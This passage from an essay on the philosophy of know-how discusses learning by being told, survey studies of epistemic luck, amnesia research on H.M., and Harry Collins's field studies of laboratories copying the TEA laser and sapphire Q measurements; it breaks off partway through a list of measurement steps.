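Grimm gives the example of a novice cook who has hardly any general cooking skill and doesn't know how to make chicken tikka masala. You talk him through the steps and write them down, and he makes a passable version. Carter and Poston could say that he already knew how to follow directions. Grimm replies that knowing how to make a curry would then be just a part of one "monster bit of know-how", along with knowing how to mix a Tom Collins. Peet adds that people who learn by practising also use abilities they already have.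 If using old abilities meant that the know-how wasn't new, hardly anyone would ever learn to do anything new, by telling or by practice.

Grimm and Peet seem right that the cook has learned something new. But he could presumably already chop an onion, stir a pot and turn down the heat, and Grimm accepts that the lesson would probably have failed if the cook hadn't already had some other know-how. Like Pavese's programs and the knitting pattern, the recipe combines things he can already do. If the recipe had called for tossing the onions by flicking the pan, he might have been in Roger's position. So Carter and Poston are right that the words put existing abilities to use, even if they are wrong that nothing new results.

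### The announcement at Paddington

Grimm thinks the debate has suffered from philosophers' narrow choice of examples, such as guitar riffs for know-how and quantum mechanics for understanding. While waiting at Paddington Station for a train to King's Cross, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train and that ticket-holders should go up one flight of stairs and turn left for a 205 bus. Grimm says everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late and knew how to get to King's Cross. They all went upstairs and found the bus. People pass on know-how like this all the time, for example by telling someone to run a jar under hot water to loosen the lid.

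One could object that the passengers didn't understand much. Grimm replies that if he gives you a mild case of flu, he has still given you the flu. The passengers could now rule out a strike or a broken train, and they already knew enough about illness and railways to see how illness could delay a train.

Facts, on the other hand, can be hard to pass on. If Xingming speaks only Chinese and Raphael only German, Xingming can't tell Raphael where Fordham is. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, Robin learns little unless she knows what those words mean. Even simple words can need interpretation. In an example Grimm borrows from Peet, Sally is hungry and asks Matt whether there is any food in his house, and he says there isn't. He might mean there is none at all, none that is his, or none he is willing to share, and Sally has to work out which.

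Grimm thinks philosophers have been comparing prepared hearers with unprepared ones. They assume that Raphael speaks Xingming's language, but their Hannah has never been on a bicycle. A fairer comparison would be with someone who already rides and wants to know how to change gear, and she might need only a sentence. Grimm concludes that facts, explanations and skills are all usually easy to pass on by telling when the hearer is prepared, and hard or impossible when she isn't. Because the hearer always has some work to do, telling someone something is never like handing over Grimm's corkscrew.

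Grimm finds the same idea in Aristotle, who says at the start of the *Posterior Analytics* that all teaching by reasoning requires the pupil to know something already. Aristotle is writing about reasoning, and Grimm himself extends the point to bicycles.

### Preparing by practice

Grimm admits that hearers have to do different kinds of work. To learn a fact, they have to work out what the speaker means. To understand something, they have to see how things are connected, and to learn how to do something, they have to be able to follow the steps. These differences matter more than he suggests, because they affect how an unprepared hearer can become prepared.

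Carlo could prepare Robin in a minute or two by explaining that a phoneme is a sound that a language uses to tell words apart, and that its allophones are the different ways of pronouncing it. For example, English speakers usually let out a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin", though they treat both as the same sound. Robin could then understand the sentence that baffled her, and Carlo would have used only words and a couple of sounds. Bill can't prepare Hannah this way. He can tell her to steer into the fall, but she has to get on the bicycle to learn what the start of a fall feels like and how far to turn the handlebars.

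Peet gives a similar explanation of why Poston's two inferences look so different. When we hear that someone has told Hannah a fact, we assume she understood it. But instructions for riding refer to sensations a beginner has never had, and Peet notes that people often have to practise a task before they can fully grasp the instructions for it. He thinks that if Hannah did understand everything Bill said, she would know how to ride, though she might not yet be physically able to.

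One of Habgood-Coote's examples makes this hard to believe. Janine is a trampoline coach who specialises in the double back somersault. She gives excellent instructions, and most of her pupils succeed. She is strong enough to do the somersault but has never had time to learn it. Habgood-Coote says she doesn't know how to do one, and that practice would give her this knowledge rather than more strength. Yet it is hard to think of anyone who understands the instructions better. Peet could reply that Janine doesn't understand them in the way a performer does. But if only practice can give her that understanding, she can't learn how to do the somersault just by being told.

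So for bicycles and somersaults, Grimm's argument seems to keep the asymmetry but move it from the telling to the preparation. Telling people more can often prepare them to learn a fact, but preparing them to learn these skills has to include practice.

Still, Raphael couldn't have learned Chinese from a few definitions either. Learning a language takes years of listening, speaking and making mistakes, and nobody can learn a first language by having it explained. Most people learned one as small children, which prepared them to learn almost any everyday fact from others, whereas learning to balance on a bicycle prepares them for little except riding. This may largely explain why facts seem easy to pass on and skills don't. When one kind of practice serves many tasks, know-how can spread by telling almost as easily as facts do. An experienced cook, for example, can learn a hundred new dishes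 from a book. But experience in a field isn't always enough, as Harry Collins found when he studied scientists trying to build a laser from published descriptions.

If this is right, Poston's contrast is real but gives little support to his conclusion about the nature of know-how. If know-how is an ability, as Ryle's followers think, we would expect it to require practice. But Cath can say that practice makes it true that Hannah could ride in her normal state, and other intellectualists can say that practice gives her a practical way of thinking about riding.

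Someone who teaches a skill well may also not be passing on know-how of her own. Carmine Caruso was one of the most celebrated brass teachers of the last century, but according to Habgood-Coote he didn't know how to play any brass instrument. He took one of his students, Julie Landsman, to conventions to demonstrate his exercises because he couldn't play them himself. Caruso knew how to teach, and his students learned to play by doing the exercises he set them.

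## Surveys of how people use the words "know" and "understand"

Many of the arguments so far depend on what it seems right to say about an imagined person, such as whether Sally knows how to find the composer's house or whether Campbell's son understands the fire. Philosophers often disagree about these cases, and someone who has spent years defending a theory may not be the best judge of them. Some philosophers have therefore asked members of the public what they would say about such cases.

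Most of the stories involve epistemic luck, which is luck in how a belief came to be true. If such luck rules out factual knowledge but not know-how or understanding, that is evidence that know-how or understanding is a different state from factual knowledge. Stanley accepts this test for know-how.

### The lucky light bulb

The best-known example comes from Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That*. Charlie wants to change a light bulb and looks it up in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, which its disgruntled author has filled with wrong instructions. But in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happened to be clear and correct. Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know *that* this is a way to change one, because he is right only by luck.

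Stanley and Williamson had already reached the opposite conclusion about a similar case. Bob learns to fly in a simulator from Henry, an impostor who intends to give him bad advice but, through incompetence, gives him good advice. Henry has also fitted a device to scramble the simulator's controls, but by chance it changes nothing. They say Bob doesn't know how to fly. Poston thinks he does, because Bob would fly as well as anyone who had taken a proper course.

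Stanley also replies to Cath. Suppose Charlie had learned from the misprint where to *buy* light bulbs. We would be just as inclined to say that he knows where to buy them, and Stanley holds that knowing where is knowledge of a fact. If he is right, the inclination can't show that know-how is something other than knowledge of a fact.

Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, think these stories mix up two kinds of luck. Intervening luck comes between what a person does and her success. For example, she takes a big hairy dog in a field for a sheep, and a real sheep happens to be hidden behind it. With environmental luck, she sees a real sheep, but the field is full of dogs that would have fooled her. Carter and Pritchard hold that both kinds rule out factual knowledge, but that know-how and understanding can survive environmental luck.

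In their version of Charlie's story, he picks the one reliable guide from a shelf of fakes. If he found this out later, they say, he surely wouldn't decide that he hadn't known how to change a bulb, though he might decide this if he learned about the misprint. They treat the house fire the same way. Campbell can understand why his house burned down if he asks the only real fire officer in a crowd of costumed partygoers, but not if he asks one of the partygoers, who makes up an explanation that happens to be right.

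### The skater and the ski instructor

Two years before Cath published Charlie's story, Bengson, Moffett and Wright (2009) surveyed people about know-how and ability. One of their characters, Irina, is a novice figure skater who is wrong about what a Salchow jump is. But she has a neurological abnormality she doesn't know about, which changes both her movements and how they feel to her, so she does a Salchow correctly every time she tries. The vast majority of participants said that she is able to do a Salchow but doesn't know how to. The survey also included a version of the ski instructor who can't do the stunts he teaches. Of 190 participants, 81% said that he knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them.

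These answers count against the simple view that know-how is just ability. They are weaker evidence against the view that know-how is an ability to do something *intentionally*, since Irina, like Hawley's Susie, is wrong about how she succeeds. Participants may also have meant only that the instructor knows how one *ought* to do the stunts, as Stanley would say.

*One More Twist* (2019) raises a different problem, that Irina's story is ambiguous. One reader might think her jumps are a series of flukes, while another might see a dependable skill that she misdescribes. They might then disagree about whether she knows how to do a Salchow only because they have interpreted the story differently.

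### Lucky understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that a person can understand something even when luck in how they learned it keeps them from knowing it. He imagined someone who has read about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains and can answer any question about it correctly. Most of the history books are wrong, though, and she chose an accurate one by chance. Kvanvig says she understands the history but doesn't know it.

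Grimm replied with a similar case. Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer hit a chestnut, which shatters, and she concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right this time, because the anvil is cold. Usually the blacksmith heats the anvil until the chestnut bursts by itself, and times his hammer to graze it at that moment. Grimm thinks that Becky neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered.

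Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested both examples in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*. In their first experiment, 154 people each read one version of Becky's story and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with either "Becky knows why the chestnut exploded" or "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded." In a version close to Grimm's, where the luck is environmental, people agreed about as strongly as when no luck was involved. In another version, Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what is in front of her. Ratings for this version fell to around the middle of the scale, but they fell equally for "knows" and "understands". Ratings for the two verbs were again similar in a second experiment, in which 46 people rated both.

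The researchers next tried an example that Kvanvig had used to support his view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms a man who can correctly explain the orbit of Mercury. Kvanvig thinks such a man would understand a great deal but know nothing. The 80 participants gave him only slightly lower ratings than someone who had studied the subject, and again it made no difference whether the question used "know" or "understand".

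In the Comanche experiments, people did use the two verbs differently, but not as Kvanvig predicted. When Rebecca happened to pick the one accurate book in a library, her luck had no effect on people's use of either verb. In the last experiment, with 98 people, her book's author had hallucinated everything in it on drugs, and it all happened to be true. People were then less willing to say that Rebecca "understands" the history, but not significantly less willing to say that she "knows" it. In both Comanche experiments, people were also more willing overall to say "knows" than "understands".

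Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that their main conclusion rests on not finding a difference. With around 20 people per story in some experiments, they could easily have missed a modest difference. But nothing they found supports Kvanvig's claim about what people would say.

Their results don't show that people use the two verbs interchangeably. In a 2016 paper, the same three researchers argue that people are more willing to say "knows why" than "understands why" when someone has a true but shallow explanation. Campbell's son is in roughly that position. Hazlett had wanted someone to test Hills's claim that ordinary speakers separate the two, and the 2016 paper gives Hills some support. It doesn't refute Sliwa, who can say that "understands why" requires more knowledge than "knows why" does.

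### Philosophers and everyone else

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, tested whether philosophical training affects the answers. They recruited non-philosophers through an online marketplace for small jobs and philosophers through blogs, and analysed responses from 448 people. Each person read one story, with or without environmental luck.

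Two of the stories were about know-how. Charlie takes a home-repair book from a library shelf, and Kenneth asks someone in an "expert" jacket at a kite club how to build a kite. In the lucky versions, all the other books or experts are fakes. The other two were about understanding. Kate finds the cause of a chemical reaction with the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with, and Fiona asks the only genuine fire officer why her house burned down. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 7. For Charlie, these were that he knew how to change a light bulb and that he knew that the book's method was a way to change one.

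| Average agreement (1–7) | Less training, luck | Less training, no luck | Master's or PhD in philosophy, luck | Master's or PhD in philosophy, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie and Kenneth know how | 5.56 | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.16 |
| Charlie and Kenneth know that this is a way | 5.78 | 5.87 | 4.40 | 5.85 |
| Kate and Fiona understand why | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Kate and Fiona know that this was the cause | 5.67 | 5.88 | 4.73 | 5.49 |

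Luck made almost no difference to whether people with less training said that Charlie and Kenneth knew the fact. The philosophers were much less willing to say this when luck was involved, but no less willing to say that Charlie and Kenneth knew how. Carter and Pritchard's theory predicts the philosophers' answers, and Carter and colleagues suggest that training helps people notice a subtle difference.

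There are several reasons to be cautious about this. Know-how ratings went up in both groups when luck was involved, and it is hard to see how luck could help. The researchers suggest that participants who had to rate both statements may have rated know-how lower in the ordinary stories to contrast it with factual knowledge. If so, the know-how figures partly reflect how the questions were paired.

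The results for understanding are also mixed. In those stories, luck's effect on ratings of factual knowledge didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The 24 participants who rated themselves highly expert in epistemology thought that luck harmed understanding as well, which is the reverse of what Pritchard would expect from them. They rated understanding 4.64 with luck and 5.85 without.

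Philosophers may also have learned their answers along with their theories. Teachers of epistemology have long used stories about fake barns and hidden sheep to show that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge, so a graduate might recognise the type of story and give the standard verdict. Carter and colleagues accept that there is no easy way to check whether philosophers' intuitions are more accurate than other people's, because the usual check is to consult more intuitions.

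### Promotions, mirages and stopped clocks

Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, got very different results with other kinds of luck. Their participants, about 1,100 in all, rated whether a character knew a fact, knew how to do something and did it intentionally, on a scale from −50 to 50. These were the lucky versions of their main stories:

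- **Email:** Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He thinks Ed got it, and writes to what he thinks is Ed's address. Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers.
- **Lottery:** Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a lottery with a cruise as the prize. He picks a number at random and loses. In the version without luck, he knows that his boss has fixed the winning number, and picks a different one.
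- **Desert:** Mary leads lost travellers towards a mirage, and there happens to be water there.
- **Radio:** Sylvia, a spy, has to send a signal at exactly 4pm. Her clock stopped at 4pm the day before, and she happens to look at it at the right moment.

| Average agreement, without luck → with luck | Knows that | Knows how | Acted intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 33 → −14 | 40 → 4 | 43 → −10 |
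| Lottery | 42 → 15 | 39 → −7 | 44 → 2 |
| Desert | 9 → −26 | 18 → −19 | 28 → −11 |
| Radio | 40 → −12 | 44 → 40 | 44 → 14 |
| Radio, reworded | 41 → −13 | 46 → 31 | 46 → 12 |

Luck lowered agreement with statements about know-how in every story except the original version of the radio story. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants had read "Sylvia knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" as meaning that she *usually* knows how. When they reran the story with "on Tuesday" and "using her device" added to the statement, luck did reduce agreement, though less than it did for factual knowledge.

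So wording explains one odd result, and the type of luck probably explains most of the conflict with Carter and colleagues. Pavese and colleagues point out that Charlie's shelf of fake books may not involve the kind of luck that destroys knowledge, since people without philosophical training said that he also knew the fact. Wilkenfeld and colleagues found the same with environmental luck in the blacksmith's shop and the library. A story in which someone keeps the factual knowledge can't show whether know-how would survive without it.

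The new results seem to support intellectualism, because ratings of know-how fell when ratings of factual knowledge fell. But luck also affects the characters' abilities differently in the two sets of stories. Charlie can keep changing light bulbs, whereas Mary couldn't reliably find water by following mirages. Someone who thinks know-how is an ability would therefore also expect Mary to get a low rating. Pavese and colleagues consider the possibility that their characters just lack skill, and answer that this wouldn't explain the ratings for know-how. That answer is hard to accept if know-how is the skill, as many of Ryle's followers believe.

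Some of the tasks are also odd examples of know-how. Saying that Alvin knows how to email the person who got the promotion may just mean that he knows her address. A better test would use intervening luck that leaves someone with a lasting skill, as in Cath's misprinted book or Bob's flying lessons, but neither team used those stories. The radio story comes closest, because Sylvia can normally send a signal on time. Luck also reduced people's willingness to attribute know-how least in that story.

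### From words to states

Surveys like these can settle claims about what people say. Kvanvig and Grimm both appealed to how their examples strike us, and a philosopher who does this needs another argument if most people don't react as expected. Pavese and colleagues offer their surveys partly to show that their own judgements don't come from their theory. Carter and colleagues, who were less happy with their results from lay people, cite J. L. Austin's remark that ordinary language can have the first word but not the last.

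How people use a word does not by itself show what it stands for. People bought and carved jade for centuries before a chemist showed that the name covered two minerals, and no survey of jade dealers would have revealed this. Similarly, English speakers might use "knows" for two quite different states, or use "knows" and "understands" for different degrees of the same state. The participants in Pavese and colleagues' surveys were all born in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Anyone repeating the surveys in Russian would first have to decide whether to translate "knows" in the questions about Sylvia as *znaet* or *umeet*.

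## Evidence from amnesia and motor learning

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man who was having more than fifty major epileptic seizures a year. He removed the hippocampus and much of the surrounding tissue from both sides of the man's brain. The seizures became rare, but the patient, whom researchers called H.M., could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He could still get better at tasks he didn't remember having tried. Critics of intellectualism often cite his case as evidence that know-how is not knowledge of facts.

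Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, describe H.M.'s life after his operation. In 1962 he had an IQ of 118 but scored only 64 on a memory test. He spent his weekdays mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, and after six months he couldn't say what his job was. In hospital he rang for the night nurse and asked, with many apologies, where he was. "Every day is alone in itself," he remarked. He had learned a few facts since the operation, though. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for the past eight years, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated.

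### Drawing a star in a mirror

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a star by drawing a line between its inner and outer outlines. He could see his hand and the star only in a mirror, so his movements looked reversed. According to AtlanticOER's *Introduction to Memory*, he made 30 attempts over three days. He improved from day to day, although the task seemed completely new to him each day. Milner published this result in 1962. Other researchers later tested him over a longer period and counted an error whenever he strayed off the star's outline. A textbook chart, Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, shows him improving over three successive days and then returning after a week, 15 days and nearly a year.

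Other patients can learn this way too. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, a task that involves trying to keep a pointer on a target on a turning disc, and found that all 28 learned it normally.

Before H.M., psychologists had treated memory as a single capacity. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire gave two kinds of memory their standard names, declarative and procedural. Declarative memory is for facts and events, which people can call to mind and usually put into words. Procedural memory is evident only in how well someone does something. H.M. could form very few new declarative memories, but he could still form procedural ones. The title of Cohen and Squire's paper uses Ryle's terms in the phrase "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that".

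### From two memory systems to two kinds of knowledge

Several philosophers have used this research against Stanley and Williamson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Procedural memory and declarative memory are separate systems.
2. Knowing how to perform a movement depends entirely on procedural memory.
3. Knowing a fact depends entirely on declarative memory.
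4. So some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

De Brigard (2019), in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems*, quotes one of its defenders, Michael Devitt, who thought that psychologists "speak with one voice on this one".

H.M.'s drawing supports the first premise much better than the second. He improved without remembering his earlier attempts, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on declarative memory. But the second premise is that none of his know-how depended on declarative memory, which would be true only if he could do the whole task without using any facts.

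### New instructions every day

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that he couldn't. Someone told H.M. what to do at every session, and he used this information while he drew, even though he forgot it afterwards. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could work out just by looking. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only because the researchers explained them again each day. Stanley and Krakauer point out that we wouldn't call someone skilled at tennis if she needed constant reminders of what a racket and a backhand are.

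Stanley and Krakauer think that H.M. improved in "motor acuity", which means making a movement more smoothly and consistently. They compare this to getting better at judging the tilt of a line, which people can do through practice without learning any facts about it. Skill at tennis requires acuity as well as knowledge, because the player has to choose the right shot and then play it precisely. Because H.M. couldn't build up the knowledge that a skill requires, they deny that he could acquire motor skills at all.

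This is a good reply to the second premise, but it concedes part of the critics' case. If H.M. heard the same instructions on the third day as on the first, the instructions can't explain why he drew better on the third. Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy therefore rely on a weaker premise, that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge, and Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this. Cath has suggested that people may need procedural memory to have know-how, even though it isn't part of know-how. Similarly, you may need eyesight to read a timetable and learn when the train leaves, but eyesight isn't part of knowing when it leaves.

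### The robot arm

An earlier paper by Krakauer and Shadmehr (2007), *Towards a computational neuropsychology of action*, describes an observation that fits badly with the claim about instructions. In a 1997 experiment, H.M. used the handle of a robotic arm to steer a cursor to targets on a screen. The targets exploded if he reached them in time, which reminded him of hunting birds as a boy, and he told the researchers about this repeatedly. After a few minutes the robot began to push his hand off course, and he learned to compensate.

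Four hours later, H.M. said he had never seen the machine. But he sat down, reached for the handle, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen. When a target appeared, he moved as if he expected the robot to push him. The researchers had assumed they would have to keep reminding him what to do, but he needed no instructions in his second and third sessions.

So Stanley and Krakauer were wrong to suggest that amnesic patients always need new instructions. They could say that H.M. reached for the handle only because he had come to associate the machine with something pleasant, which is close to Krakauer and Shadmehr's explanation. Or they could say that he knew what to do but couldn't put it into words. They already accept that this can happen, as in their example of a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers but can swing his fists and say "this is how you fight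 a southpaw". If H.M. was like the boxer, he had kept some factual knowledge outside declarative memory, and the argument's third premise is false.

### A pilot who forgot the aim of the game

A more recent case gives Stanley and Krakauer better support. In *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues studied L.S.J., a woman who had lost almost all of her hippocampus on both sides after a viral infection. They first asked her to move one coloured circle onto another, but she kept forgetting the aim. L.S.J. had been a keen amateur pilot, so they turned the circles into an aeroplane and a runway, and the problem disappeared.

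Over three days, L.S.J. practised steering the plane while the computer reversed left and right. Her aim improved by about 23 degrees, compared with about 27 for ten healthy people of similar age. When the researchers switched the reversal off, the healthy people easily went back to reaching normally, but L.S.J. kept making reversed movements. She also completely failed to learn a game in which she had to remember which way each of several keys moved a helicopter.

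McDougle and colleagues conclude that people can learn some movements without this part of the brain, but that it helps them choose between actions and remember strategies that worked. L.S.J. is only one patient, and she had some damage elsewhere in her brain. Still, her results are hard to reconcile with the idea that motor skill is entirely procedural. The 28 patients who learned rotor pursuit normally may have done so because the task requires few decisions.

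H.M. did worse than healthy people on almost every motor task. His epilepsy drugs had probably damaged his cerebellum, which helps to control movement, so his poor performance is weak evidence of how much declarative memory contributes to motor skill.

### Why the brain evidence doesn't settle the question

These studies can show which parts of a task a person can still learn after a particular kind of brain damage. They suggest that choosing an action and refining it depend on partly different mechanisms. But drawing a conclusion about know-how from these results requires assuming that declarative memory is the same thing as knowledge of facts, which the patients' performance can't show.

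Stanley had questioned this assumption in an earlier book. He noted that psychologists divide declarative memory into memory for particular events and memory for general facts. Perhaps, then, procedural memory also stores propositions, but about ways of doing things. According to Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, this shows only that procedural memory *could* be propositional. They also cite the philosopher Jessica Brown's objection that if the two systems store different kinds of propositional knowledge, practical knowledge still isn't a kind of theoretical knowledge.

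Schwartz and Drayson complain that some intellectualists rely on brain research when it supports them and reinterpret it when it doesn't. This criticism seems to fit Stanley and Krakauer, who use amnesia to argue that skill requires knowledge of facts, but say that the part of skill that survives amnesia isn't knowledge. Their opponents also read too much into the research when they treat "procedural" as another word for know-how. De Brigard thinks that the standard division of memory is probably wrong, and that philosophers' categories don't match those of psychologists. He says no experiment will settle the dispute unless philosophers restate it in terms that experiments can test.

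### When practice spoils a good instruction

Research on healthy people shows how instruction and practice combine, and that they can conflict. In an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer, people moved a cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle, without seeing their hand. The cursor always went 45 degrees anticlockwise of their hand's movement. The researchers explained this and told them to compensate by aiming 45 degrees clockwise of the target.

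The instruction worked immediately, but people's errors grew as they kept practising. They had begun to adapt automatically to the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went, and this adaptation spoiled the deliberate correction. Many were frustrated and had no idea why they were getting worse. So people can understand a correct instruction, follow it successfully, and then do worse because of what they learn without noticing.

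Automatic adaptation also causes trouble in mirror tasks. If your pencil seems to drift left, you naturally move it right, but in a mirror that reverses left and right, you see it move further left. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* points out that this makes H.M.'s success puzzling, since he presumably couldn't rely on a conscious strategy. In its experiment, several days of practice slowly made automatic adaptation better suited to a mirror task, though people differed a good deal.

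The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes motor learning as the joint work of brain systems for perception, decision-making and action. That fits with Stanley and Krakauer's view that a coach can tell or show an athlete which movement to make, but the athlete has to practise to make it precisely. Experts can benefit from new information too. When high jumpers found out that they could go over the bar backwards, they had to learn a new movement and then refine it.

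### What the ball catcher gets wrong

Someone who has mastered a skill may be wrong about how she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson. When players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight. These eye movements are part of how they catch it, but the players believe they are tracking the ball the whole time.

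Some philosophers take this as evidence that know-how doesn't require true beliefs about one's method. Intellectualists can answer that a player may have a true belief as well as the false one. She catches ball after ball on purpose, so she acts as she would if she believed moving her eyes this way would work. On some theories that is enough for her to believe it, but anyone who thinks people must be able to acknowledge what they believe will disagree.

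The player's mistake is also less serious than that of Hawley's Susie, who thinks her smoking annoys Joe when her tapping does. The player intends to catch the ball and does so, and she is wrong only about what her eyes are doing.

H.M. once misdescribed his own method too. In a card-sorting test he correctly switched between sorting by colour, shape and number, but at the end he assumed he had used one rule throughout. He had probably forgotten the other rules. The ball players have normal memories, so forgetting doesn't explain their mistake.

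Mistakes like this matter for teaching. A player who tells a child never to take her eyes off the ball doesn't follow that advice herself. The advice may do no harm, because the child's eyes may learn to jump ahead anyway. But sometimes a beginner needs what the expert leaves out, as when a cricket coach tells a beginner only to watch the ball. Batsmen face balls travelling at up to 160 kilometres an hour. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, cite research showing that advanced batsmen predict the ball's path partly from how the bowler's arm moves before he lets go. Elite batsmen differ in this even from other skilled players.

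Stanley and Williamson now describe skill as a disposition to gain the knowledge one needs at the moment of acting, such as where this ball will land. A batsman can't give his pupil that knowledge beforehand, because he doesn't have it yet. He could tell her which movements to look for, but only if he knows which ones he uses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that knowing how to do something is different from knowing how to explain it, so the best player may not be the best teacher.

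A pupil can therefore trust an honest expert, understand every word and still not learn what makes the method work. She may pick up what the explanation left out if she can watch the expert and practise under supervision, but someone who has only a written description can't do either.

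## Field studies of laboratories trying to copy each other's work

Scientists who want to repeat someone else's experiment often have only a written description to work from. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, found cases in which scientists succeeded only after spending time with someone who had already done the experiment. They knew the field and its vocabulary, so they were about as well prepared as readers can be, and on Grimm's view such readers should usually be able to learn what they need from a written description.

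Collins puts this down to tacit knowledge, an idea that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced. Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." We can recognise a friend's face among a million others, for instance, but usually can't say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean either that we can't say everything we know at one time or that there are things we could never say. Collins counts both as tacit knowledge, which for him is whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into words, diagrams or instructions.

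### Building a laser from a journal article

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. Electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single spark, but a laser needs a discharge that spreads evenly. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved this problem by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it, so that a spark had no time to form. This was the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

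Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned from one another to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. To check that he hadn't missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for articles that cited the original papers. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. He then drew a diagram of who had learned from whom.

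A laser suits this kind of study because it is easy to tell whether it works. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had planned a similar study of gravitational-wave detectors, but the physicists who built them disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything yet. They could judge a detector only by its results, but could trust those results only if they already thought the detector was good. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress.

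Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as articles. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Of the twelve links between laboratories in his diagram, four involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time. Visitors often went home, built a laser that didn't work, and had to call or visit again.

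No one learned to build a laser from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built one. Ordinary testimony is different, since Campbell could tell his son what the fire officer had said without having looked at the wiring. This finding about intermediaries rests on just two reports of failed attempts, so it is much weaker than the finding about written sources.

### The short lead and the banister rail

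Collins's best-known example of what the written sources left out is the length of one wire. A circuit diagram for the laser shows a line running to the top electrode from a capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, but it doesn't show how long the wire should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. The laser didn't work with a wire that long, because longer wires resist sudden changes in current more strongly, an effect called inductance.

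Someone who had seen a working laser would build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because the other laboratory had. The wire connecting these parts would then be short enough for the laser to work, even if nobody in either laboratory knew that its length mattered.

Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit *knowledge*. He argues that if nobody knew about the wire, the short wires came from copying and not from anything the builders knew. He seems right that they knew nothing about the wire's length, but they did know how to build a working laser. In this they resemble the ball players who are wrong about what their eyes do. An intellectualist could say that the builders knew that building it *like this* was a way to make it work, and that they had to see a working laser to know what "like this" meant. So the example shows that people can pass on know-how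 without understanding why the method works, but it doesn't show that know-how isn't knowledge of facts.

The electrodes caused the opposite problem. One laboratory gave others the equations for their curved shape and the impression that they had to be made very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked perfectly. The laboratory that failed needed to know only that a rough shape would do. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

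### How long a sapphire rings

An object's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, as a bell's do after someone strikes it. An object with a high Q loses very little of its energy with each vibration. The designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, so that the mirrors' own vibrations would interfere less with the signal, and sapphire looked like the best material.

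Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a long failure to repeat some Russian measurements. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists in Glasgow, Perth, Stanford and elsewhere tried to match this, but none got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999. At the crystals' frequency of around 40,000 vibrations a second, vibrations in a crystal with the highest Moscow Q would take about 37 minutes to fall to half their size, compared with less than five minutes for the best result elsewhere.

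The measurement has four steps:

1. Hang a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread or wire, and clamp the ends above it.
2. Pump the air out of the chamber around it.
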